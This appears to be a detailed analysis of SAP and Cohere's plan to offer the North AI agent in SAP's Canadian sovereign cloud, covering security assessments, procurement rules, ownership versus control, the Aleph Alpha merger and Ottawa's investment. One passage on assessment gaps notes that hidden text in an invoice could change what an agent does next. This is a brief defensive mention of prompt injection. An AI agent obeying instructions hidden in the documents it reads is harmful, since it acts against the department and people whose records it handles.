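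The programme does not cover classified or national security systems. SAP wrote in June that its alliance with Bell would keep "national security systems" under Canadian control, but a Cyber Centre assessment of this kind would not qualify the service to run them.

### SAP's assessments and the missing agent

SAP says its Canadian sovereign cloud completed its PBMM assessment in July 2025. In March 2026, SAP announced that it had also completed the Protected B High Value Asset overlay, a set of additional requirements for particularly important systems that mainly strengthens integrity and availability. According to AWS, 68 of the overlay's 137 controls are already in the Cloud Medium profile and 69 are new. AWS was the first cloud provider to complete an assessment against the overlay, in October 2024.

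SAP listed five products in the assessment:

- S/4HANA Private Cloud Edition, its main ERP software
- SAP Business Technology Platform
- SAP Analytics Cloud, for reporting and planning
- SAP Integrated Business Planning, for supply chains
- SAP Fieldglass, for managing contract workers

The list does not include North or any Cohere model. It may have grown since, so a buyer should ask for the latest summary report.

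Because North would run on an assessed platform, its lower layers would already be covered. A second assessor would not need to start from nothing on the locks at the data centre or the screening of SAP's administrators. But the Cyber Centre assesses a provider's services individually. AWS's *Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (CCCS) Cloud High and Cloud Medium Assessments* lists 172 assessed services and features as of 18 September 2026, and describes periodic assessments of new ones. If Amazon has to submit its new services, SAP would presumably have to submit an agent platform from another company.

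The division of work depends on how SAP sells North. The table applies the Government of Canada's general rules to three possible arrangements.

| Layer | North as a finished service | Department installs North on SAP's platform | Department installs North on rented servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access and data | Department | Department | Department |
| North itself | Supplier | Department | Department |
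| Platform underneath | Supplier | Supplier | Department |
| Servers and building | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |

The February announcement suggests the first arrangement, in which SAP takes on most of the work. "Supplier" could still mean SAP, Cohere or both, and the contract would need to specify which company fixes faults in North. The department would still decide which clerks can use the agent and which records the agent can search. If the department set those permissions too broadly and the agent showed a clerk someone else's medical note, SAP's assessment would not excuse the department.

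In the other two arrangements, the department's own project team has to secure North. The Government of Canada's *Security Playbook for Information System Solutions* gives these teams a starting list of controls for PBMM applications, which they must tailor to their system.

The standard controls may also miss some of the ways agents fail. The Cyber Centre describes its requirements as tailored to "traditional cloud computing". An ordinary access test would show whether the agent's account is allowed to open an invoice, but not necessarily whether hidden text in the invoice could change what the agent does next. An assessor could still test for this, and a department should explicitly ask for that test.

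The plan with Bell would probably need more assessment too. The Cyber Centre looks at the physical security of data centres and the screening of staff with privileged access. SAP's assessment predates On-Site, so it almost certainly did not include a Bell building.

Nakisa, a Montréal business software company, needed about 18 months to show that it met roughly 300 assessment criteria (Osman, 2026, *Canadian firms are ready to help with digital sovereignty*). It already met most of them through other certifications and spent the time mainly on documentation. At that pace, an assessment of North that began on the day of the February announcement would finish in August 2027. SAP knows the process and can reuse existing evidence, so North's assessment may well be faster.

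The Cyber Centre checks whether a supplier protects data properly. It largely leaves the question of foreign law to the people who write the purchasing rules, so a service can pass its assessment without being sovereign. Amazon, for example, has Cloud High assessments but is still subject to the US CLOUD Act.

### The Sovereign Canadian Cloud competition

Those rules have so far favoured American suppliers. Ottawa spent almost $1.3 billion on US cloud services between 2021 and November 2025, mostly with Microsoft (Karadeglija, 2025). *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants* (Cosh, 2026) reported in October that the department had since signed new contracts worth $67.7 million with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

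The wider market is similar. Three US firms receive 85 percent of Canadian cloud infrastructure spending, and RBC estimates that another three account for about 88 percent of businesses' use of large general-purpose AI models. RBC does not make clear whether the second figure covers only Canada.

In August 2025, Shared Services Canada began consulting suppliers about a separate purchase of Canadian sovereign cloud services. It wanted data to stay in Canada at all times. It also wanted every provider, up to its ultimate parent company, to be free of foreign laws that could let another government access the data or disrupt the service without Canada's consent. According to Cole Cioran of the research firm Info-Tech, the consultation documents also required a Canadian vendor to have its headquarters in Canada and to be owned and controlled by Canadian citizens or permanent residents.

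After the consultation, Shared Services Canada added a size limit, announcing in its *Request for Information* that only small and medium-sized businesses could bid. It used Statistics Canada's definition, which usually means fewer than 500 employees. The law firm Fasken (2026) describes a related federal programme that counts affiliated companies towards a limit of 499. The cloud notice does not mention affiliates, but it applies the foreign-law test to parent companies.

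SAP would fail on both grounds because it is too large and has a German parent. Bell is also far too large and has an American subsidiary. Cohere does business in several countries and may also exceed the size limit, especially after it merges with Aleph Alpha. Adding Canadian partners would therefore not help if SAP were the bidder.

A small Canadian host might bid with SAP as a subcontractor. The arrangement could work if the host ran the servers and SAP only supplied software for the department to operate. It would be much harder to defend if SAP's staff ran the system, as they do with On-Site, because a company with a German parent would again control part of the service.

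SAP could not easily use trade law to challenge its exclusion either. Canada's trade agreement with the EU normally gives European companies some rights to compete for federal contracts, but Shared Services Canada invoked a national security exception that removes this purchase from all trade agreements. Even so, the US Trade Representative listed Canada's sovereign computing initiative as a trade barrier in March 2026, according to RBC.

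The competition was due to open by the end of September 2026, with contracts lasting an estimated 99 months. No public solicitation or award appears to have followed. The department warned that its dates could change and that it might not advertise some smaller, targeted purchases, so it could have bought something without announcing it.

SAP could still sell to Ottawa if it were excluded from this competition. The sovereign purchase covers basic computing infrastructure and the platform tools that come with it, whereas SAP mostly sells finished business software. Officials are planning a single route for buying software and other platform services, and held webinars on a marketplace model in January 2026. Shared Services Canada's notice about that route includes no ownership condition, although it is only a request for information. The rules for this marketplace probably matter more to SAP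 and Cohere than the sovereign cloud competition does.

SAP may also lack an agreement under the existing system. In July 2026, Ottawa had agreements with eight firms to provide cloud services for Protected B information, Osman reported, and ThinkOn, an Ontario company, was the only Canadian one. Tech Policy Press' *What does a sovereign cloud really mean* describes ThinkOn as the only non-American provider on the government's approved list. If both refer to the same list, SAP, a German company, isn't on it, though it can still sell through other contracts, as it already does.

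Cohere could also reach federal departments through a platform run by the government itself. Shared Services Canada plans to work with leading Canadian AI companies to develop a "sovereign made-in-Canada" AI platform for use across the government. The Government of Canada described the plan in February 2026 without naming a supplier or a launch date. Cohere is an obvious candidate because it signed a memorandum with the government in August 2025 to explore uses of its technology in the public service. If departments could get Cohere's models from the government's own platform, they would need SAP's version mainly for its connection to SAP records.

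Outside the SAP partnership, Cohere and Bell also belong to a group of four Canadian companies that plans to build AI infrastructure in Canada, according to Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026). The group would have an advantage over SAP in any purchase that favours Canadian ownership, though Bell's size would still rule it out of the competition for small businesses.

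### AI for All

The federal government published its AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the innovation department (ISED) promised a "build-partner-buy" approach to infrastructure. Canada would build key capabilities at home whenever possible, and work with trusted allies or buy existing products when appropriate. SAP, a German company, could fit under "partner" or "buy", particularly since the strategy names Germany as Canada's main partner in a new alliance on sovereign technology.

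The government's strategy can be quoted in support of either a Canadian control test or a Canadian ownership test. The government wrote that infrastructure must be "operated under Canadian control and Canadian law", not that it must be Canadian-owned, and promised to keep welcoming investment from hyperscalers where Canadians benefit. But elsewhere in the strategy, it treats its reliance on infrastructure that Canada does not own as a strategic weakness.

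The government also promised to become an "anchor customer" for Canadian companies, a large early buyer whose orders help a company grow and reassure other customers. It would use its Buy Canadian policy to give growing domestic firms revenue and credibility before they export. Cohere, which has its own profile in the strategy, clearly fits. SAP isn't Canadian, but Cohere would receive some of the money from an SAP contract that included North.

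The minister wrote of more than 150,000 innovators at over 3,500 "Canadian companies". When SAP responded to the strategy later that month, it repeated the numbers but wrote of "companies" building AI "in Canada", and added that it was proud to be one of them. The changed wording covers SAP, which is a German company with Canadian staff.

Federal officials described three companies working on a procurement chatbot as based in Ottawa, although each has its headquarters abroad, according to *Disguise Canadian?* (Collins, 2026). A preference for Canadian suppliers has little effect if a local office is enough to make a supplier Canadian.

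### Whether to judge by ownership or control

Ownership is much easier to check than control. An official can usually look up a company's parent in an afternoon, but confirming that nobody in Germany can influence a Canadian payroll system requires repeated audits. A parent company can also change its policy on local staff. Tech Policy Press argues that Canadian-owned providers give Canada more control because they are under Canadian jurisdiction. It expects alternatives to American providers to cost somewhat more.

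There is also an economic argument for buying from a Canadian host, since the money can pay for engineers and data centres that would make the next purchase easier. Osman quotes Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, who sees federal purchasing as a way to protect Canadian data but worries that paperwork will keep smaller companies out.

However, a Canadian-owned supplier may depend on foreign companies for everything else. Cohere is the main customer of a new AI data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, that the American company CoreWeave operates, according to RBC. Checking only Cohere's ownership would not reveal this. Ottawa supported the arrangement under its own sovereign computing strategy. RBC, which is a partner of Cohere and uses North, thinks the arrangement raises reasonable questions but probably helps Canada overall.

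ITIF argues that "sovereignty" puts data control, resilience and legal jurisdiction under one label, which pushes governments towards ownership and location as easy answers. This is a fair criticism of the size limit in particular. A host with 300 employees may be free of foreign law and still struggle to recover from a major outage. The Canadian rule would exclude a larger company that could do the job better, even an entirely Canadian one.

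SAP's June article proposes that Ottawa judge suppliers by legal and operational control, asking whose laws apply, who operates the infrastructure and whether Canadians can rely on it in a crisis. These are good questions. SAP does well on daily operations because its staff are in Canada, but its German parent exposes it to foreign law, which is as much a problem under SAP's test as under an ownership test. SAP is in effect asking Canada to accept some exposure to Germany in return for software that departments already know.

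That may be a sensible trade for a finance system, because moving a department's accounts to another product is expensive and risky. It makes less sense where a good Canadian product exists. Federal officials are already considering Nakisa's software for parts of human resources, finance and property management, according to a briefing note Osman obtained. Ottawa could reasonably require Canadian ownership for basic hosting, where it has several domestic suppliers, and use a strict control test for specialised software.

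A control test would need evidence beyond the supplier's own claims. The Digital Governance Council's *Framework for Digital Sovereignty* (2023), a Canadian standard revised in 2026, sets minimum requirements for protecting and governing systems against "jurisdictional risks". Departments could ask SAP and Cohere to complete the standard's verification programme, SovereignReady, and to agree to contract terms on encryption keys, staff access and what happens if a foreign government intervenes.

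### The European test

North is also part of SAP's plans for Europe, where Cohere, rather than SAP, is the foreign company. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty, according to *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* (Stan, 2026). The highest would require EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from non-EU laws. The levels would apply to sensitive public work in areas such as health, finance and the courts.

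Cohere would probably fail at the top level, even after merging with Aleph Alpha. Its current shareholders would own about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent. Some of Cohere's shareholders, including SAP, are European, but there is no sign that Europeans would control the company. It would have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto and keep Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez. It would remain subject to Canadian law and probably American law. Hiring only EU nationals for European government work would solve the staffing problem but not the others.

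Dutch authorities acted on similar concerns in May 2026, when they blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, the cloud provider that runs the Netherlands' digital identity system, for €100 million. European governments might worry less about a Canadian owner than an American one, but the EU's proposed top level does not distinguish between them, at least in Stan's summary.

SAP would meet the ownership requirement more easily because it is a German company, but its large US business could make it harder to meet the requirement for independence from foreign law. SAP therefore has the better claim in Europe and Cohere in Canada, and a strict test in either place would count against one of the partners.

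Cohere might avoid the problem by supplying only the model. SAP could run a private installation of Command A+ in its German data centres with European staff, which would make SAP the cloud provider under the act. Whether this would satisfy the top level depends on how the final law treats a provider's suppliers.

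## What has been delivered, and what each company gains

In a June 2026 article, four months after the announcement, SAP Canada still described its work with Cohere as a plan, writing that the partnership was "designed to deliver" sovereign AI solutions. By late August, SAP Canada's list of news releases showed five items since the February announcement: the security assessments in March, the June article, and pieces about hockey statistics, International Women's Day and Indigenous culture. None of the headlines mentioned North becoming available to customers, a specific customer or a second country, although SAP and Cohere had presented the plan as a global one that would begin in Canada.

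In October, EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026) still described offering North in the Canadian cloud as SAP's plan. This is weak evidence because the outlet seems to have taken the description from the February announcement. The best sign of progress is SAP's guide to its Sapphire conference in May, which lists North among the AI platforms that customers can choose in their region. Conference guides often mix finished products with planned ones, so the listing doesn't establish that a Canadian ministry could start using North.

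It is also unclear whether SAP and Bell have turned their memorandum into a contract, since they could have signed one without announcing it.

The project has not necessarily failed. SAP's first customer may not want publicity, or a security assessment could explain the long silence. According to EconoTimes, SAP's chief financial officer, Dominik Asam, told Reuters in October that SAP had recently signed agreements with government bodies and defence contractors. Reuters did not identify them or give the terms. One of them could be Canadian, though nothing connects any of these deals to North.

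Public contract records may not settle the question either. Federal departments publish their contracts worth more than $10,000, but the entries usually give only the supplier, the amount and a broad category, so a purchase of North through SAP might look like any other purchase of SAP software. A prospective buyer would learn more by asking SAP Canada for the name of a current user and an order form that lists North.

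### What Cohere gets from SAP

According to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026), Cohere reported 300 customers in October 2026. SAP has more than 400,000. If one in a thousand of them bought North, Cohere would gain 400 customers and more than double its total. The Canadian offer has a much smaller initial market, because SAP has only about 180 sovereign cloud customers worldwide.

Cohere also says that its customer count grew 20-fold in a year, which would mean that it had about 15 customers in the autumn of 2025. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts its revenue for that year at US$240 million, so each customer would have paid about US$16 million on average. A few very large contracts could explain this, but Cohere is more likely counting only one kind of customer, such as organisations with a large contract or with North. The growth is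 probably real, but the 20-fold figure is not a good measure of it.

SAP can save Cohere a lot of work with each new customer. To sell directly to the provincial agency that ordered the air filters, for example, Cohere would have to get through the agency's purchasing process, satisfy its security staff and arrange access to its SAP records. SAP already has a contract with the agency, runs the system that holds the invoices and controls the approved routes for outside agents to read them. Adding North to that contract could be much quicker than starting a new one, if the agency's purchasing rules allow it.

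### What SAP gets from Cohere

SAP needs a model that some of its more cautious customers will accept. Asam told Reuters that clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere it shouldn't go. He said export controls and the European debate about technological sovereignty had made such questions part of the buying decision, alongside price and performance. He also said SAP wanted models from regions including Europe and Canada.

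Cohere's Command models help with both concerns because they come from Canada and SAP can run them on machines that have no connection to Cohere. The choice of machines does more to protect the data than the models' origin, because the customer's invoices go wherever the model runs.

Asam suggested that a model's origin matters more to some customers than to others. A customer in the United States might refuse anything built with a Chinese model, he said, while open-weight models from any country can do some back-office work, including SAP's own. A large defence department would view a model's origin differently from a small business. This distinction is sensible, and it suggests that the Canadian offer will appeal to a fairly narrow group of SAP customers. Others, such as a furniture maker in Manitoba, may prefer whichever model is cheapest.

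SAP also wants customers to move from their own servers to its cloud. It plans to end mainstream maintenance of its older ERP software at the end of 2027, so many organisations will soon have to decide where to run their next system. A ministry that has stayed out of the cloud because its records are sensitive might be more willing to move if the hosting is Canadian. If it also wants AI, it could use North without sending those records to an American company. If the ministry moved, SAP would earn money from the whole ERP system, probably far more than from its share of the North licence.

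### Who would sell, bill and support North

The two companies have not disclosed which of them will sign the customer's contract, send the bill and provide support, or how they will split the revenue.

SAP Canada would most likely sell North as an addition to its cloud contract and pay Cohere a share. This would fit how the two companies presented North in February, as part of SAP's cloud. It would also be convenient for a ministry, which would have one bill and one company to contact about problems. Alternatively, the customer could buy a licence from Cohere, and SAP would only host the software. Cohere would then keep a direct relationship with the customer, but the customer would have two contracts to manage.

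If the agent recommends paying for all 400 filters when only 380 arrived, SAP's gateway may have returned an incomplete record, North may have searched the wrong folder, or Command may have misread the right document. With two contracts, each supplier could reasonably ask the agency to prove that the other was not at fault. With a single contract, SAP would have to find the cause, although it would probably need help from Cohere's engineers if the fault was in the model. A good contract would specify how quickly those engineers must respond and whether they may see the invoice.

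### Other models and other partners

SAP has many alternatives to Cohere. It said at its Connect conference on 7 October that Joule Studio, its tool for building agents, offers more than 70 models. Its product chief, Manoj Swaminathan, said this choice helps customers avoid relying too heavily on one provider and control what they spend on processing text. SAP has not said how many of those models it would run in its Canadian sovereign cloud. The number is probably much smaller, because a strictly local service can only use models that have open weights or whose makers allow private installation.

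Besides Cohere, SAP has a second non-American supplier in Mistral. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) describes the two as the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China. If Cohere raised its prices or fell behind, SAP could offer Canadian customers Mistral's models on the same machines. Processing would stay local, but the models would no longer come from a Canadian company.

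Cohere, for its part, has several ways to reach customers without SAP:

- Bell is a partner and a customer, and its investment arm has now bought shares in Cohere.
- The accounting and consulting firm PwC announced a global alliance with Cohere in October 2026, starting in Canada. Cohere supplies the models and the agent platform and PwC the consulting, Stan reported.
- HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, became one of Cohere's preferred partners for installing its systems in Canada and Germany, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* (2026). They plan to start with insurance, financial services and manufacturing, and their products would include North.
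- Cohere also has a partnership with Microsoft and a memorandum with the Swedish defence company Saab to work on AI for its GlobalEye surveillance aircraft, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*.

An SAP customer could therefore get North without waiting for SAP's version. PwC or HCLTech could install it on the customer's own servers and connect it through one of SAP's approved routes. The customer would have to arrange the hosting and security itself, and might lose the single contract.

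PwC's and HCLTech's announcements with Cohere were no more detailed than SAP's, which makes the gaps in SAP's look less unusual. Neither named a customer or gave a contract value or timetable, though PwC's said the work would start in Canada. Cohere's list of partners therefore shows how many companies want to sell its products, but it is much weaker evidence of how many organisations have bought them.

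The lists of partners, customers and investors also overlap. For example, Dina names Bell and PwC among Cohere's customers, along with Fujitsu and the banks RBC and TD. A partner can properly use the product it sells, but a purchase by a company that owns shares in Cohere, or earns fees from installing its software, is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a hospital with no other connection to Cohere.

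### The October financing round

Cohere raised its latest money in a "Series E", its fifth main round of selling shares to private investors. Cohere (2026) gave the target in Canadian dollars, C$7 billion, while Bloomberg reported the round in US dollars. The two sets of figures look inconsistent at first, because Cohere gave a valuation of C$35.7 billion and Bloomberg US$20.5 billion. They agree once the new money and the exchange rate are taken into account:

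| | Canadian dollars | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's value before the new money | 28.7 billion | 20.5 billion |
| New money, if the round reaches its target | 7 billion | 5 billion |
| Value afterwards | 35.7 billion | 25.5 billion |
| Most that Ottawa will invest | 1.6 billion | 1.14 billion |

Cohere had not yet raised the full amount. On 29 October it announced a first close, meaning an initial group of investors had committed and others could still join. It declined to give the sum, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

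The price is high compared with Cohere's sales. Cohere reported that its annual recurring revenue (its current subscription income scaled up to a full year) grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September 2026, but it did not publish the amount. If the figure a year earlier was still below US$240 million, as seems likely, it is now no more than roughly US$640 million, and investors would be paying at least 32 times that. Such a price makes sense only if Cohere keeps growing very fast for several years, which is one reason it wants partners with as many customers as SAP.

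The companies of Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, lead the round. They committed €500 million in April, which Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* calls "structured financing". This usually means a deal with special terms, such as a loan that can turn into shares, so the amount may not correspond directly to a percentage stake in Cohere. Schwarz also sells a European cloud service, STACKIT, so Cohere's lead investor competes to some extent with SAP, which rents out its own sovereign infrastructure in Germany.

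The American chip maker Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, have also invested in Cohere. Cohere has more than 60 investors in all, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026).

Dina does not list SAP among the investors in this round. If SAP has kept the shares in Cohere and Aleph Alpha that it bought in 2023, the merger will combine them into one holding of undisclosed size. That holding would probably be a small share of a company worth C$35.7 billion, so SAP would influence Cohere mostly through its customers.

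### The merger with Aleph Alpha

In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a plan for Cohere to buy Aleph Alpha. They signed the agreement on 16 September and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year if regulators approved. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that Cohere was in the "final steps" of the purchase on 29 October. No announcement of its completion appears to have followed by early December.

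Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha, according to an anonymous source in BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*, although the companies call the deal a merger. The split of shares, about 90 percent to 10, supports the source's account. Aleph Alpha brings specialists who help organisations install AI, as well as relationships with the German government, and Cohere needs both to sell in Europe.

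Combining with Aleph Alpha, a smaller company, will change how Cohere is run. The combined Cohere will have more than 1,000 employees. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become its chief operating officer, and Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach will run research, Riehl reported. In April the companies planned a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany, but by September they were describing two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin. The change may be mostly symbolic, but a buyer looking for a Canadian company would not want it.

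Cohere is also making promises to two countries. Chadwick told Reuters that Cohere would commit to using European infrastructure and meeting Europe's sovereignty requirements, according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026). When it signed the agreement, Cohere (2026) called Canada and Germany its "home countries" and promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". These commitments do not conflict as long as Cohere has enough money and staff for both, but if a serious fault appeared in North in Ottawa and Berlin on the same day, Cohere would have to decide whose engineers to help first.

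The merger is mostly good for SAP. It already works with Cohere in both countries, and a supplier with staff in Germany would find it easier to support SAP's European customers.

### Ottawa's conditions

The federal government has committed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere and will pay in stages. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters. By 2030, it must also create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. The other conditions are to fund research partnerships, create opportunities for students and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

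Larger figures have also circulated, as in MobileSyrup's headline *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026). Trinh describes the C$4 billion as planned spending on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, which probably includes the C$1.7 billion for computing. The government's conditions contain only the smaller figures, so those are the ones to hold Cohere to.

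If Ottawa invests the full amount at the announced price, it will own about 4.5 percent of Cohere, which is normally too little to block a decision. The published conditions do not include a board seat, a veto over a sale or a requirement that Canadians own most of the company, though the full agreement may contain terms the government has not announced.

The staged payments give Ottawa more influence than its percentage suggests. If Cohere moved its headquarters to Berlin before the last payment, the government could presumably withhold the rest of the money. After that payment, its influence would depend on whatever penalties it has negotiated.

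Public bodies were supporting Cohere before October. In March 2025, the federal government agreed to put up to C$240 million into Cohere's C$725 million project for computing capacity in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025). That September, the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada and another investor committed US$100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). PSP Investments, which manages the pensions of federal public servants, had also invested.

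### Arguments about public ownership

Prime Minister Mark Carney made the government's main argument when he announced the investment. He said that the most powerful AI systems belong to very few companies in very few countries, and that Canada needs an alternative it can govern itself. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models makes this argument more persuasive than it would have been a year earlier. Training competitive models costs billions, and a Canadian company that cannot raise the money at home may have to sell itself to a foreign one.

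Owning shares also lets taxpayers make money if Cohere succeeds, which a grant would not. The government describes the investment as commercial, and private investors are buying at the same time, which offers some protection against paying far too much.

If Cohere's value fell by half, the public would lose about C$800 million on paper. Cohere's best model scores well below the leading ones, so Ottawa would be relying on the company to catch up with much richer competitors or to find enough customers who care more about control than performance.

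The harder problem is that Ottawa would own shares in Cohere and buy from it while also writing the rules for AI. It has promised to act as an "anchor customer" for growing Canadian firms. Suppose a department spends C$10 million a year on North. At 32 times revenue, that contract would notionally add C$320 million to Cohere's value and about C$14 million to the government's stake, more than the department pays in a year. Investors would not apply the multiple so mechanically, but an official comparing North with a rival should have no such reason to prefer it. It would help to keep the people who manage the shares out of purchasing decisions and to publish the reasons for each large contract.

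The government has ways to keep Cohere in Canada other than public ownership. Under the Investment Canada Act, it can already review foreign takeovers and block them on national security grounds. It could also have offered Cohere large contracts with conditions attached. Those methods would have cost less or at least bought something useful, but they would not have given Cohere billions of dollars to train better models. The investment is therefore easier to justify as a way to make Cohere competitive than as a way to control it.

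The Canadian government's 4.5 percent stake in the company could concern some buyers abroad, such as a European ministry that worries about American influence over its suppliers. The stake should not worry them much, because it is small and the German government has also endorsed the merger.

### What a buyer of a "Canadian" model can rely on

A department that chose Cohere because it is Canadian should decide what it meant by "Canadian." Cohere's Canadian incorporation and headquarters are fairly secure because Ottawa has made them conditions. But the arrangement with Berlin would presumably satisfy the headquarters condition, since "Canadian headquarters" does not mean the only headquarters.

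Cohere's ownership is less certain. In April, before the October round, BetaKit's source said that Cohere would remain majority Canadian-owned and controlled and that its intellectual property would stay in Canada. If Cohere raises the full C$7 billion, the new investors will hold about 20 percent of the company, with Ottawa providing less than a quarter of the money. Canadians may well still own most of Cohere, but outsiders cannot check because it is a private company.

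The model is the safest part of the purchase because the open-source licence for Command A+ stays valid no matter who owns Cohere. North is riskier because the department needs Cohere's permission to use it and Cohere's engineers to fix it. A new owner could raise the price, move the support team or stop developing the on-premises version.

Ottawa's conditions don't give other customers much protection against this, because they are promises to the federal government that a province or a bank probably couldn't enforce in court. Such a customer needs its own contract terms. These could require notice if Cohere's headquarters or control changed, and let the customer leave without a penalty and keep using the installed version of North while it looks for a replacement.

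If SAP sells North to a customer, these terms have to go into the customer's contract with SAP. An ordinary change-of-control clause applies to the company that signs the contract, so it would let the customer leave if somebody bought SAP Canada but not if somebody bought Cohere. The clause would have to name Cohere as well, and SAP would need matching rights in its own agreement with Cohere before it could promise that North would keep running.
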